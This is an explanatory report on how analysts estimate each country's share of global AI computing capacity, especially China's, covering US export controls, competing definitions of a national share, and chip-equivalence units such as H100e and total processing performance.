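# Estimating each country's share of the world's AI computing capacity, and China's in particular

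## AI chips, computing capacity and export controls

A country's share of the world's AI computing capacity, or "compute", is the fraction of all chips built to train and run AI models that is available to it, weighted by the chips' speed. No government or company publishes a count by country. Researchers infer the shares from chipmakers' revenue, customs records, satellite images, criminal indictments and rental contracts, and their results differ, most of all for China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running digest from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI hardware, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

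China's share gets the most attention because the United States has been trying since 2022 to limit it through export controls, which require a licence to send certain chips or chipmaking equipment abroad. To judge whether the controls work, analysts need a rough estimate of China's computing capacity.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, then combines them with the parameters through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each calculation is simple, and most can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor does only a few at once, while an AI chip has a great many small arithmetic units that do the multiplications in parallel. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, developed its AI chips from graphics chips, which is why people still call them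 GPUs (graphics processing units).

The usual measure of a chip is the number of operations it can perform per second, which depends on how many bits it uses to represent each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. AI developers have learned to use less precise numbers, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* traces the common formats from 32 bits down to 8 or 4. A chip's arithmetic units sit idle unless numbers reach them fast enough, so every advanced AI chip carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory that is now the most expensive part of the chip.

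A single chip is of little use for building a leading AI model. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the number of GPUs that trained GPT-4 at about 25,000. A job that occupies 25,000 chips for three months would take one chip more than 6,000 years. Companies therefore install thousands of chips in one data centre and join them with very fast cables. Each chip does part of the work, and the chips must exchange results constantly, so slow links would leave them idle. As of March 2025, the most powerful of these machines was Colossus, which belonged to the AI company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives its hardware cost as about $7 billion and its power demand as about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

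Training and running a model make different demands on hardware. During training, the chips process a vast body of text, compare the model's predictions with what actually came next, adjust every parameter slightly, and repeat for weeks or months. The largest training runs need one big, tightly linked cluster. Running the finished model, called inference, needs only a small group of chips for each request, and a company can spread those groups over many sites. Inference also depends more on memory and on the links between neighbouring chips, so a chip that performs many operations per second can still be slow at answering questions.

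### Who designs, makes, buys and rents out the chips

Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD have theirs made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all of the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on silicon. The Chinese company Huawei designs Ascend chips but makes them through a separate supply chain because US controls restricted its access to TSMC.

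By Epoch AI's count, these five designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of their computing capacity. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of the chips shipped in 2025. A country's share can look quite different depending on whether an estimator uses the stock of all chips delivered to date, like the 20 million figure, or the flow of chips added in a given period, because the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

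The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies, known as hyperscalers, use some of their chips and rent out others. Anthropic, the American AI developer, is by far the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, but the chips are in Amazon's data centres. Smaller companies also rent out chips, and both kinds of company may have customers in other countries. When a customer abroad uses the chips over the internet, export lawyers call it "remote access". The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes this as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware.

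### The export controls on China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Five dates matter most for China's supply:

- 7 October 2022: BIS announced the first broad licence requirements for sending advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
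- 17 October 2023: BIS redrew the thresholds to catch more chips and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).
- 9 April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip made for China, as Nvidia (2025) reported with its quarterly results.
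- 15 January 2026: BIS opened the way to sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 by moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: BIS issued a rule on rented chips, which requires licences for supplying large amounts of computing power remotely to Chinese companies; the law firm Jones Day summarised it in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

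The government also made smaller changes between these dates, such as partly loosening the H20 restriction later in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* has a longer timeline. The legality of renting chips had been unclear for years. Before the last rule, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review.

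### The chips that recur

Nvidia changed the chips it sold in China each time the US tightened its export controls. The 2022 rule used two tests, a chip's performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links, and sold them legally in China. The 2023 rule replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, bringing both chips under the controls. Nvidia then introduced the H20, this time reducing computing performance. AMD also prepared a cut-down chip, the MI308X.

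The dates and descriptions below follow *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the method notes for Epoch AI's sales database. The last column gives each chip's status under the rules above.

| Chip | First shipped | What it is | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | June 2020 | Nvidia's leading AI chip until the H100 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 | A100 altered for China | Until October 2023 |
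| Nvidia H100 | Late 2022 | Leading chip of 2023–24 and the usual yardstick for other chips | Restricted since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 | H100 altered for China | Until October 2023 |
| AMD MI308X | December 2023 (release) | AMD's MI300X altered for China | Blocked in April 2025; large shipments before then uncertain |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 | Heavily weakened chip of the H100's generation | Licence needed since April 2025 |
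| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | H100 with more memory (141 GB against 80 GB) | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | First main chip of the Blackwell generation | Outside the January 2026 opening |
| Nvidia B300 | Mid-2025 | Blackwell chip with more memory | Outside the January 2026 opening |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | In volume by 2024 | China's main home-designed AI chip in 2024 | Chinese product |
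| Huawei Ascend 910C | Small numbers in 2024 | Successor with more than twice the 910B's speed | Chinese product |

This literature often uses Nvidia's names for its chip generations. The H100, H200, H800 and H20 are all "Hopper" chips, so a count of Hoppers can combine chips of very different power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) repeats an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200.

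You et al. estimate that the chip versions Nvidia made for China accounted for around 15% of its AI chip sales during the periods when it could legally export them.

### Why no official count exists

No statistics office receives the information needed to count AI chips by country. Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and what they do disclose is organised for investors. Nvidia, for example, breaks down its revenue by billing location. In the quarter that Fortune (2025) reported on, customers invoiced in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion, but Nvidia added that goods billed there are "almost always shipped elsewhere". Chips may also be resold along the way, since companies such as Dell and Supermicro build many of the servers. Each sale is a chance for diversion, the movement of chips out of the legal supply chain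 towards a forbidden buyer, and smugglers do not report their shipments honestly. Host governments have mostly not asked data centres what they contain. Malaysia's trade minister said only in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). China publishes national computing totals in exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second), but these are not counts of AI chips. Harithas expects Beijing to go further and deliberately obscure its real capacity, hiding weaknesses as well as strengths. He offers no documents to prove this forecast, but estimators have to allow for the possibility.

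### How estimators state their uncertainty

There is no count to check against, so most estimates multiply several uncertain quantities, and serious ones include a range. The standard way to get the range is Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and looking at the spread of the results.

The total computing power of the Ascend 910B chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 depends on how many there were and how fast each one is. The chip comes in variants with different published speeds, from about 560 to 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 1,979 trillion for an Nvidia H100. If Huawei shipped about 400,000 chips with an average speed of 680 trillion, the middle of that range, their combined peak speed equals that of about 137,000 H100s (400,000 × 680 ÷ 1,979). This total is written as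 137,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of chips is equally likely to lie anywhere between 300,000 and 500,000, and the speed of each chip anywhere between 560 and 800 trillion operations per second. A computer picks one value from each range at random. If it picks 430,000 chips and 600 trillion operations per second, the total is 130,000 H100e. If it next picks 360,000 and 750 trillion, the total is 136,000. After ten thousand rounds, the analyst sorts the answers and discards the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The rest run from about 100,000 to 180,000 H100e. This is the 90% interval, the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of holding the true value. Multiplying the two lowest inputs and then the two highest would give a wider range, 85,000 to 202,000, but independent draws rarely put both inputs at the same extreme.

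The full calculation has the same structure but more parts. You et al. added the 910C, of which Huawei made perhaps 50,000 in 2024, and estimated 180,000 H100e for the year, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000. Epoch AI reports that most of the intervals in the sales database also span a factor of about two.

An interval of this kind reflects the estimator's judgement about the inputs, and adding random draws to the simulation does not correct a bad judgement. Most analysts put the 910B's 2024 shipments at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported only 200,000. If the Financial Times was right, those chips came to about 69,000 H100e, well below the bottom of the illustrative range.

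## What it means for a country to have computing capacity

Two analysts can agree about every AI chip on Earth and still disagree about China's share, because "China's compute" has at least four meanings:

- Location: the chips inside the country's borders, whoever owns them.
- Ownership: the chips that belong to companies with headquarters in the country, wherever the chips are.
- Access: the chips that the country's companies can use, including chips they rent from foreign owners.
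- Production: the chips that the country's companies can supply in a given period, usually a year.

The right measure depends on the question. Access is the one to use for judging what models Chinese companies can train this year. If the rest of the world cut China off, those companies would immediately lose the chips they rent abroad, but the chips in China would keep running. Estimating China's capacity in that case requires location for the starting point and production for the rate at which China could replace its chips.

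According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on compute as a tool of AI policy, "sovereign" capability can mean all capacity in a country, or only capacity that also belongs to a company or other group there. Governments often don't specify which they mean.

A country's share of production also depends on whether chips are counted by where they are designed or where they are made. The American share is very large by design and small by fabrication, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Most comparisons count chips by designer. Epoch AI, for example, expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

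Location and ownership are easy to confuse because the American figures for each are similar. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity is located in the United States, and five American companies own 71%. The second figure includes chips those companies keep abroad and leaves out other American owners. Two of these, xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, had about 1.4 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, out of a world total of roughly 20 million. Including them raises the American share by ownership to about 78%.

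Ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, probably more than any other AI developer, and owned very little of it. OpenAI rents mainly from American companies, so this barely affects the US total. The distinction matters much more when a Chinese company rents chips abroad, because Epoch AI's ownership figures credit those chips to the cloud company and don't count them as Chinese.

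### An invented world of 100 chips

A hypothetical world has 100 identical chips and three countries. Country A designs most of the chips and has the big cloud companies. Country B makes a few chips of its own and faces A's export controls. Country C mostly hosts data centres for other people.

| Chips | Where they are | Who owns them | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | A | Companies from A | Companies from A |
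| 5 | A | Companies from A | A company from B, on an exclusive contract |
| 15 | B | Companies from B | Companies from B |
| 3 | C | Companies from B | Companies from B |
| 10 | C | A company from C | A company from B, on an exclusive contract |
| 5 | C | A cloud company from A | Anyone who pays by the hour |

B's own companies made 8 of the 15 chips in B. Companies from A designed the other 92 chips in the world. The shares come out like this:

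| Definition | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 67% | 15% | 18% | 100% |
| Ownership | 72% | 18% | 10% | 100% |
| Access | 67% | 38% | 5% | 110% |
| Production, by design | 92% | 8% | 0% | 100% |

So B has 8%, 15%, 18% or 38% of the world's chips, and all four figures are correct. People can quote the 8% to argue that A's export controls are working, or the 38% to argue that they have failed.

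Shares by location add up to 100% because a chip can only be in one place. Shares by ownership do too, as long as the estimator picks one owner for each chip. Shares by access add up to 110% in the table because the five chips for hire by the hour are open to customers from all three countries and are counted once for each.

Access shares would add up to 100% again if the analyst counted the hours each country's customers used. Suppose customers from A and B each use those five chips two-fifths of the time and customers from C use them the rest. Then A has 64%, B has 35% and C has 1%. Nobody outside the cloud companies has the data to do this for real countries. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies with headquarters in China, and none would say.

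ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the clearest real example of an access estimate. It adds the chips inside China to those that Chinese companies can reach remotely, and puts the total at about an eighth of the world's compute. The article says that the United States would presumably have some access to the rest, and that American customers could presumably use some of the remotely accessible chips counted in China's total. An eighth is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much compute China can use, but subtracting it from 100% does not give the American share.

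### Stock, flow and chips that are not running

A share also depends on whether the analyst counts the stock of chips (all those in place) or the flow (those added over a period). Suppose B has 20 of the world's 100 chips on 1 January. During the year the world adds 200 chips and B gets 10 of them. B's share of the flow is 5%. Its share of the stock is 30 out of 300, or 10%, down from 20%. If B keeps getting 5% of new chips, its share of the stock will keep falling towards 5%.

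If the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, as it has recently, about half of all the capacity ever delivered is less than nine months old. A country that loses its supply of new chips for a year therefore falls far behind, even if it keeps every chip it has.

Most published figures for chip stocks are running totals of deliveries, so they can include chips that are not yet working and chips that have failed or been retired. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, whereas Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023. Ignoring these losses probably causes only a small error for now, because old chips are few and slow compared with new ones.

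The delay between sale and operation is a bigger problem. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Somebody then has to build the server, ship it, install it and connect it to power, and Epoch AI says installation alone can take weeks or months. With capacity doubling every nine months, a three-month delay would mean that about a fifth of all the capacity ever sold was not yet running.

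CoreWeave gives a real case with a shorter delay, which Epoch AI put at about five weeks in late 2025. By its estimate CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of that year and 852,000 in total, so about 8% of the company's capacity was waiting for power. (Epoch AI also gives a count of 79,000 waiting chips, but this does not fit its own totals of 497,000 chips deployed and 520,000 owned.)

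Within a single database, Epoch AI estimates most companies' holdings from sales but xAI's from the capacity of its working data centres, which tends to make xAI look slightly smaller than the sales method would. The figures also exclude chips and other goods that Nvidia has not yet sold or delivered, an inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

### Hard cases

The definitions are simple, but they can be hard to apply to a particular chip, as in the five cases below. All five involve Nvidia chips, so all count as American when classified by where the chip was designed.

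| Chip | Location | Ownership | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, rented by ByteDance | Malaysia | United States | China |
| In an American company's cloud region in Germany | Germany | United States | Customers from many countries |
| In Virginia, rented by a Chinese company | United States | United States | China |
| Smuggled to a company in Shenzhen | China | China | China |
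| Bought by an American cloud company, waiting for power | Wherever it is stored | United States | Nobody yet |

The Johor chip counts for a different country under each definition, and for a fourth country, Taiwan, if production means fabrication. The ownership column is also less certain than it looks. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a similar arrangement in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud. Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani would formally own and operate a cluster worth about $2.5 billion, that it had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and that it was not clear who was funding the expansion. According to The Decoder, Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them. But if a tenant paid for a cluster that only it used, renting would differ from owning mostly in legal form.

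The chip in Virginia gives a Chinese company the same computing power as an identical chip in Shanghai, but the company's access is less secure. Because the chip is in the United States and has an American owner, the US government can legally end the arrangement, and since November 2026 it has required licences for larger arrangements of this kind. An estimate based on access counts both chips equally, despite this difference in security.

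The definitions agree on the smuggled chip, but the records are wrong because Nvidia's books show a sale to somebody else, most likely a server assembler or a small cloud company in Asia. Epoch AI therefore leaves smuggled chips out of its main ownership figure for China and estimates them in a separate category, which users of the database have to switch on.

The German case is a question of law, because Germany and the United States can both claim authority over the same building. Germany can invoke the territorial principle, under which governments commonly claim authority over what happens on their territory. The United States can invoke the nationality principle, under which a government can claim authority over its own companies abroad. Neither claim guarantees control, which depends on whether the company cooperates, on treaties and on what the government can enforce.

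### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how often the German situation arises. They collected data on 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about "sovereign compute projects", then checked the sources by hand. When Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

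Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. The total was $360 billion, including projects that nobody had built yet. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service there, which is close to ownership but not identical. Their results, rounded, were:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
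|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran less than a fifth of the projects, but these made up about half of the investment because they were much larger. Chinese companies ran about 5% of the investment, mostly inside China, with only about 1% of the total abroad. Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment, but that figure counts Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the share is about 49%.

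The paper's headline figure is that the United States could claim some legal authority over 76% of the world's compute. The calculation takes an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and adds 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

This treats every project with an unknown operator as not American. Among the projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75% of the investment. If the unknown ones follow the same pattern, the total rises to about 89%, and if all of them are American it reaches 93%. Accounting for missing data on China would lower the total, since some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects and Chinese data centres are less likely to have American operators. The 54% is also a weak point, because Synergy's figure is for the capacity of hyperscale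 data centres, which do far more than AI. The finding that American companies run a large part of the compute outside their own country looks solid, but the 76% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Countries can depend on foreign chip designers as well as foreign operating companies. In every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues found information on the GPUs, the chips were American-designed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracked 185 government-backed projects in its 2026 index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, and found that Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

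### The Oxford censuses

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers associated with the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to separate these layers for every country in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025). They ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the chip vendors come from. These questions correspond to location, ownership and production by design. They leave out access, which makes sense because they study public clouds, which are meant to be rented by outside customers.

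ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a study that counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres that a provider offers to customers under one place name. The study covered nine providers from the United States, China and Europe and found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The United States had 26 regions with AI chips, China 22 and the European Union 27. If being "compute sovereign" requires both the data centres and a domestic company to run them, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. The nine providers make up about 70% of the market, so a country that relies on small local ones may look more dependent than it is.

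These counts are a very poor guide to shares of computing capacity. The European Union has one more region than the United States, but that does not mean it has more AI compute. An earlier census by the same team, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), shows the problem more clearly. It covered six providers as of October 2023 and found 27 regions with GPUs in China and 22 in the United States. Eight of the American regions offered Nvidia's H100, the best chip at the time, but none of the Chinese regions did. Most of the Chinese regions had the V100, a chip from 2017. The experts interviewed for the study generally agreed that American regions also had more chips of any given type, but none could or would give numbers, because the providers treat them as highly confidential.

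The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now runs an automated version that divides regions into smaller "availability zones" and grades each zone by the best GPU offered there. A zone that offers just one type of top-grade chip gets the top grade, no matter how many of those chips it has.

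## Measuring different chips in one unit

A total for a country needs a rule for how many of one chip equal one of another. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which the Huawei example above used:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The 1,979 trillion is the H100's peak speed, the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Epoch AI uses "dense" speeds, which assume that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero.

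Epoch AI chose the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because readers can understand a number of familiar chips more easily than a number of operations. It measures speed in 8-bit operations because the major developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to run and train models. For chips without an 8-bit mode, it uses 16-bit speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* instead measures clusters in 16-bit operations, so its raw figures are about half as large for the same machine, although the ratio between two chips usually stays the same.

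ChinaTalk applied the formula to the chips it thinks Chinese buyers have acquired. The speeds below are the ones its totals imply.

| Chip | Number of chips | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | H100s per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 624 | 0.32 | 62,363 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 296 | 0.15 | 223,658 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 666 | 0.34 | 201,798 |
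| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 1,519 | 0.77 | 498,971 |

Under this formula, 1.5 million H20s count as less than half as much compute as 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. The formula has no term for links, memory or software, so the H800's slower links don't lower its score.

### Why the H20 is better than its rating

An AI model produces its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, so it fills 70 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter.

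An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, enough to go through the model 48 times. Its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 tokens in that second, so they are idle nearly all the time. An H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it reads 4 terabytes per second, enough to go through the model 57 times, so it is about a fifth faster for a single user.

In practice, operators serve many users at once, so each pass through memory produces a token for every user. The H20's arithmetic units are then fully busy at about 37 users and the H100's at about 295, which favours the H100. But the chip also has to read each user's conversation so far from memory, and users can't share those reads, so memory can remain the limit when conversations are long. ChinaTalk's judgement that the H20 is "arguably more powerful" than the H100 at inference is therefore true only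 for some uses.

In training, by contrast, the chip applies each parameter it reads to thousands of tokens at a time, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit, and an H20 can fairly be rated at 15% of an H100.

### Why Ascend chips may be worse than their rating

No chip reaches its peak speed in real work. Well-run training jobs get perhaps 35–50% of it. H100e can still be a fair unit if every chip loses about the same fraction, but Huawei's chips probably lose more than Nvidia's.

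On paper, the 910C is worth 0.77 of an H100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, found in its own testing that the chip reached about 60% of an H100's performance. At 0.6, the 650,000 chips in the table come to 390,000 H100e, about a fifth less than ChinaTalk's figure. The paper also concludes that the 910C achieves about 80% of its theoretical speed, but this treats DeepSeek's result as 60% of the H100's theoretical speed. If DeepSeek compared the two chips' actual speeds, the 910C reached less than 60% of its own theoretical speed, because the H100 reaches only 70–75% of its theoretical speed in the tests the paper cites.

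The gap is wider for training. Nvidia has refined its programming tools, CUDA, for more than fifteen years. Developers often say that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, crashes frequently and is poorly documented, and Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to keep their systems running. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). As recently as November 2026, The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reported that training on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering.

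ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* goes much further and puts the 910C slightly below the H20 for training, even though the 910C's H100e rating is five times the H20's. The chips' arithmetic speeds can't explain that ranking, so it would have to come entirely from software, reliability and the links between chips. It seems too pessimistic as a general rule, though it could describe a particular failed project.

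Any discount for software also goes out of date quickly. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, describes an AMD chip that served the same model 19 times faster in May 2026 than in February, after programmers made three changes to a piece of open-source software. Huawei's tools could improve in the same way.

Huawei's other approach is to link more chips together. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk argued that analysts should compare whole systems, citing Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and reaches about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips reaches about 180,000 trillion. Counting in H100e already includes this extra speed, because the CloudMatrix figure is the sum of the speeds of its 384 chips. Huawei's design could still change the fraction of that speed that developers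 get in practice.

### Number formats and total processing performance

Epoch AI says the choice of 8 bits rarely matters, because chips usually double their speed when the number of bits halves. The exceptions affect comparisons between Nvidia's newest chips and the chips China has.

The B300 does about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, because Nvidia gave it extra 4-bit compute. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*, the B300's generation has 1.5 times the 4-bit compute of the original Blackwell chips. The H200 and the 910C have no fast 4-bit mode, so they process 4-bit numbers at about their 8-bit speed.

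| Measure | Ascend 910C | H200 | B300 | 910Cs per B300 | H200s per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations (trillion per second) | 752 | 989 | 2,500 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | 1,504 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit operations (trillion per second) | 1,504 | 1,979 | 15,000 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Total processing performance | 12,032 | 15,832 | 60,000 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

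The 910C's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, which is fine for much inference, but training at 8 bits normally needs floating-point numbers (numbers with a movable decimal point). The H100 has an 8-bit floating-point mode, so a developer who trains at 8 bits on H100s would have to use 16 bits on 910Cs, and would get 752 trillion operations per second per chip instead of 1,979 trillion. For that developer, a 910C is worth 0.38 of an H100, half its H100e rating, before counting any software problems.

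Careful writers can also confuse number formats. ChinaTalk's article on unequal compute lists the dense 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B200 as about 10 petaflops (10,000 trillion operations per second), but that is the chip's 4-bit speed. Its 8-bit speed is about half that.

The last row of the table is total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US export rules use. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, using whichever number format gives the highest result. It is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 for an H100 and 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 for a B300. Multiplying by the bits keeps a company from changing its chip's rating by quoting a different format.

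The October 2023 rules require a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for chips above 1,600 if their performance per area of silicon is high enough. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the H100 and H200 exceed the threshold almost tenfold, which fits the 1,600 figure. The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Nvidia designed the chip to fit just under another threshold in the same rules, which starts at 2,400.

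TPP also doesn't measure memory, which is how a chip that is good at inference stayed legal to export. Somala's *Ban the H20* (2025) argued that the United States had aimed its controls at training while inference was becoming central to AI progress. A month later, the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 that referred to the bandwidth of its memory and links. The January 2026 rule on the H200 uses both TPP and memory bandwidth, and applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

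The effect of number format on national shares depends on how fast developers adopt 4-bit numbers. Earlier formats took three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI. Each step towards 4 bits makes America's Blackwell chips count for more relative to the H200s that China may buy. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* projects that, with unrestricted H200 exports, the United States would have between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much compute as China, depending on the adoption of 4-bit numbers and on how many H200s China wanted.

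### One forecast in two units

Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip exports and smuggling, forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026, excluding chips rented abroad. He expected about 320,000 B300-equivalents (with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000) when he rated the chips by their value for training, and about 670,000 when he rated them by their value for inference.

The difference comes from the chips he expected China to get. About 60% of his training total was H200s and about 25% was Ascends made in China. An H200 counts as 0.26 of a B300 by TPP but 0.6 by memory bandwidth, because it reads 4.8 terabytes per second from memory and the B300 reads 8. For the Ascend 910C, the figures are 0.2 and 0.4. Switching from TPP to memory bandwidth therefore raises the H200s from 192,000 B300-equivalents to about 436,000, and the Ascends made in China from 80,000 to 160,000.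 Including the other 15%, smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad, the total is close to 670,000.

Changing the unit would raise China's share of the world's new compute by less than it raises the forecast, because other countries also buy older chips, which gain from the change too. But the effect on the share would still be large, because most new American capacity is Blackwell chips, which gain little.

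In hindsight, the forecast's H200 component looks far too high in any unit. Measured by TPP, it equals about 730,000 chips. Tom's Hardware reported that by August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 on the Chinese mainland. Both companies could get more under their US licences, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

Memory bandwidth is also a crude measure of inference performance. Epoch AI has since published a more detailed one, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for operations, memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent is working through a long task. According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the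 task used in the index has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens for each request.

On this index a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in large racks, counts as eight H200s, compared with 1.7 by memory bandwidth. Grunewald's 730,000 H200s would therefore amount to about 91,000 B300-equivalents for inference on this index, compared with 436,000 by memory bandwidth. Switching from training to inference can thus raise or lower China's figure, depending on the kind of inference.

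The links in Nvidia's racks explain part of this. Wing cites a measurement in which a B200 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. Worldwide, Blackwell chips had about 73% of the inference capacity on Epoch AI's index in mid-2026 but 50% of the peak operations. Because the United States bars Blackwell exports to China, the chips inside China would probably make up a smaller share of the world's capacity on this index than they do in H100e. Chinese companies that rent Blackwells abroad would still get the extra inference capacity.

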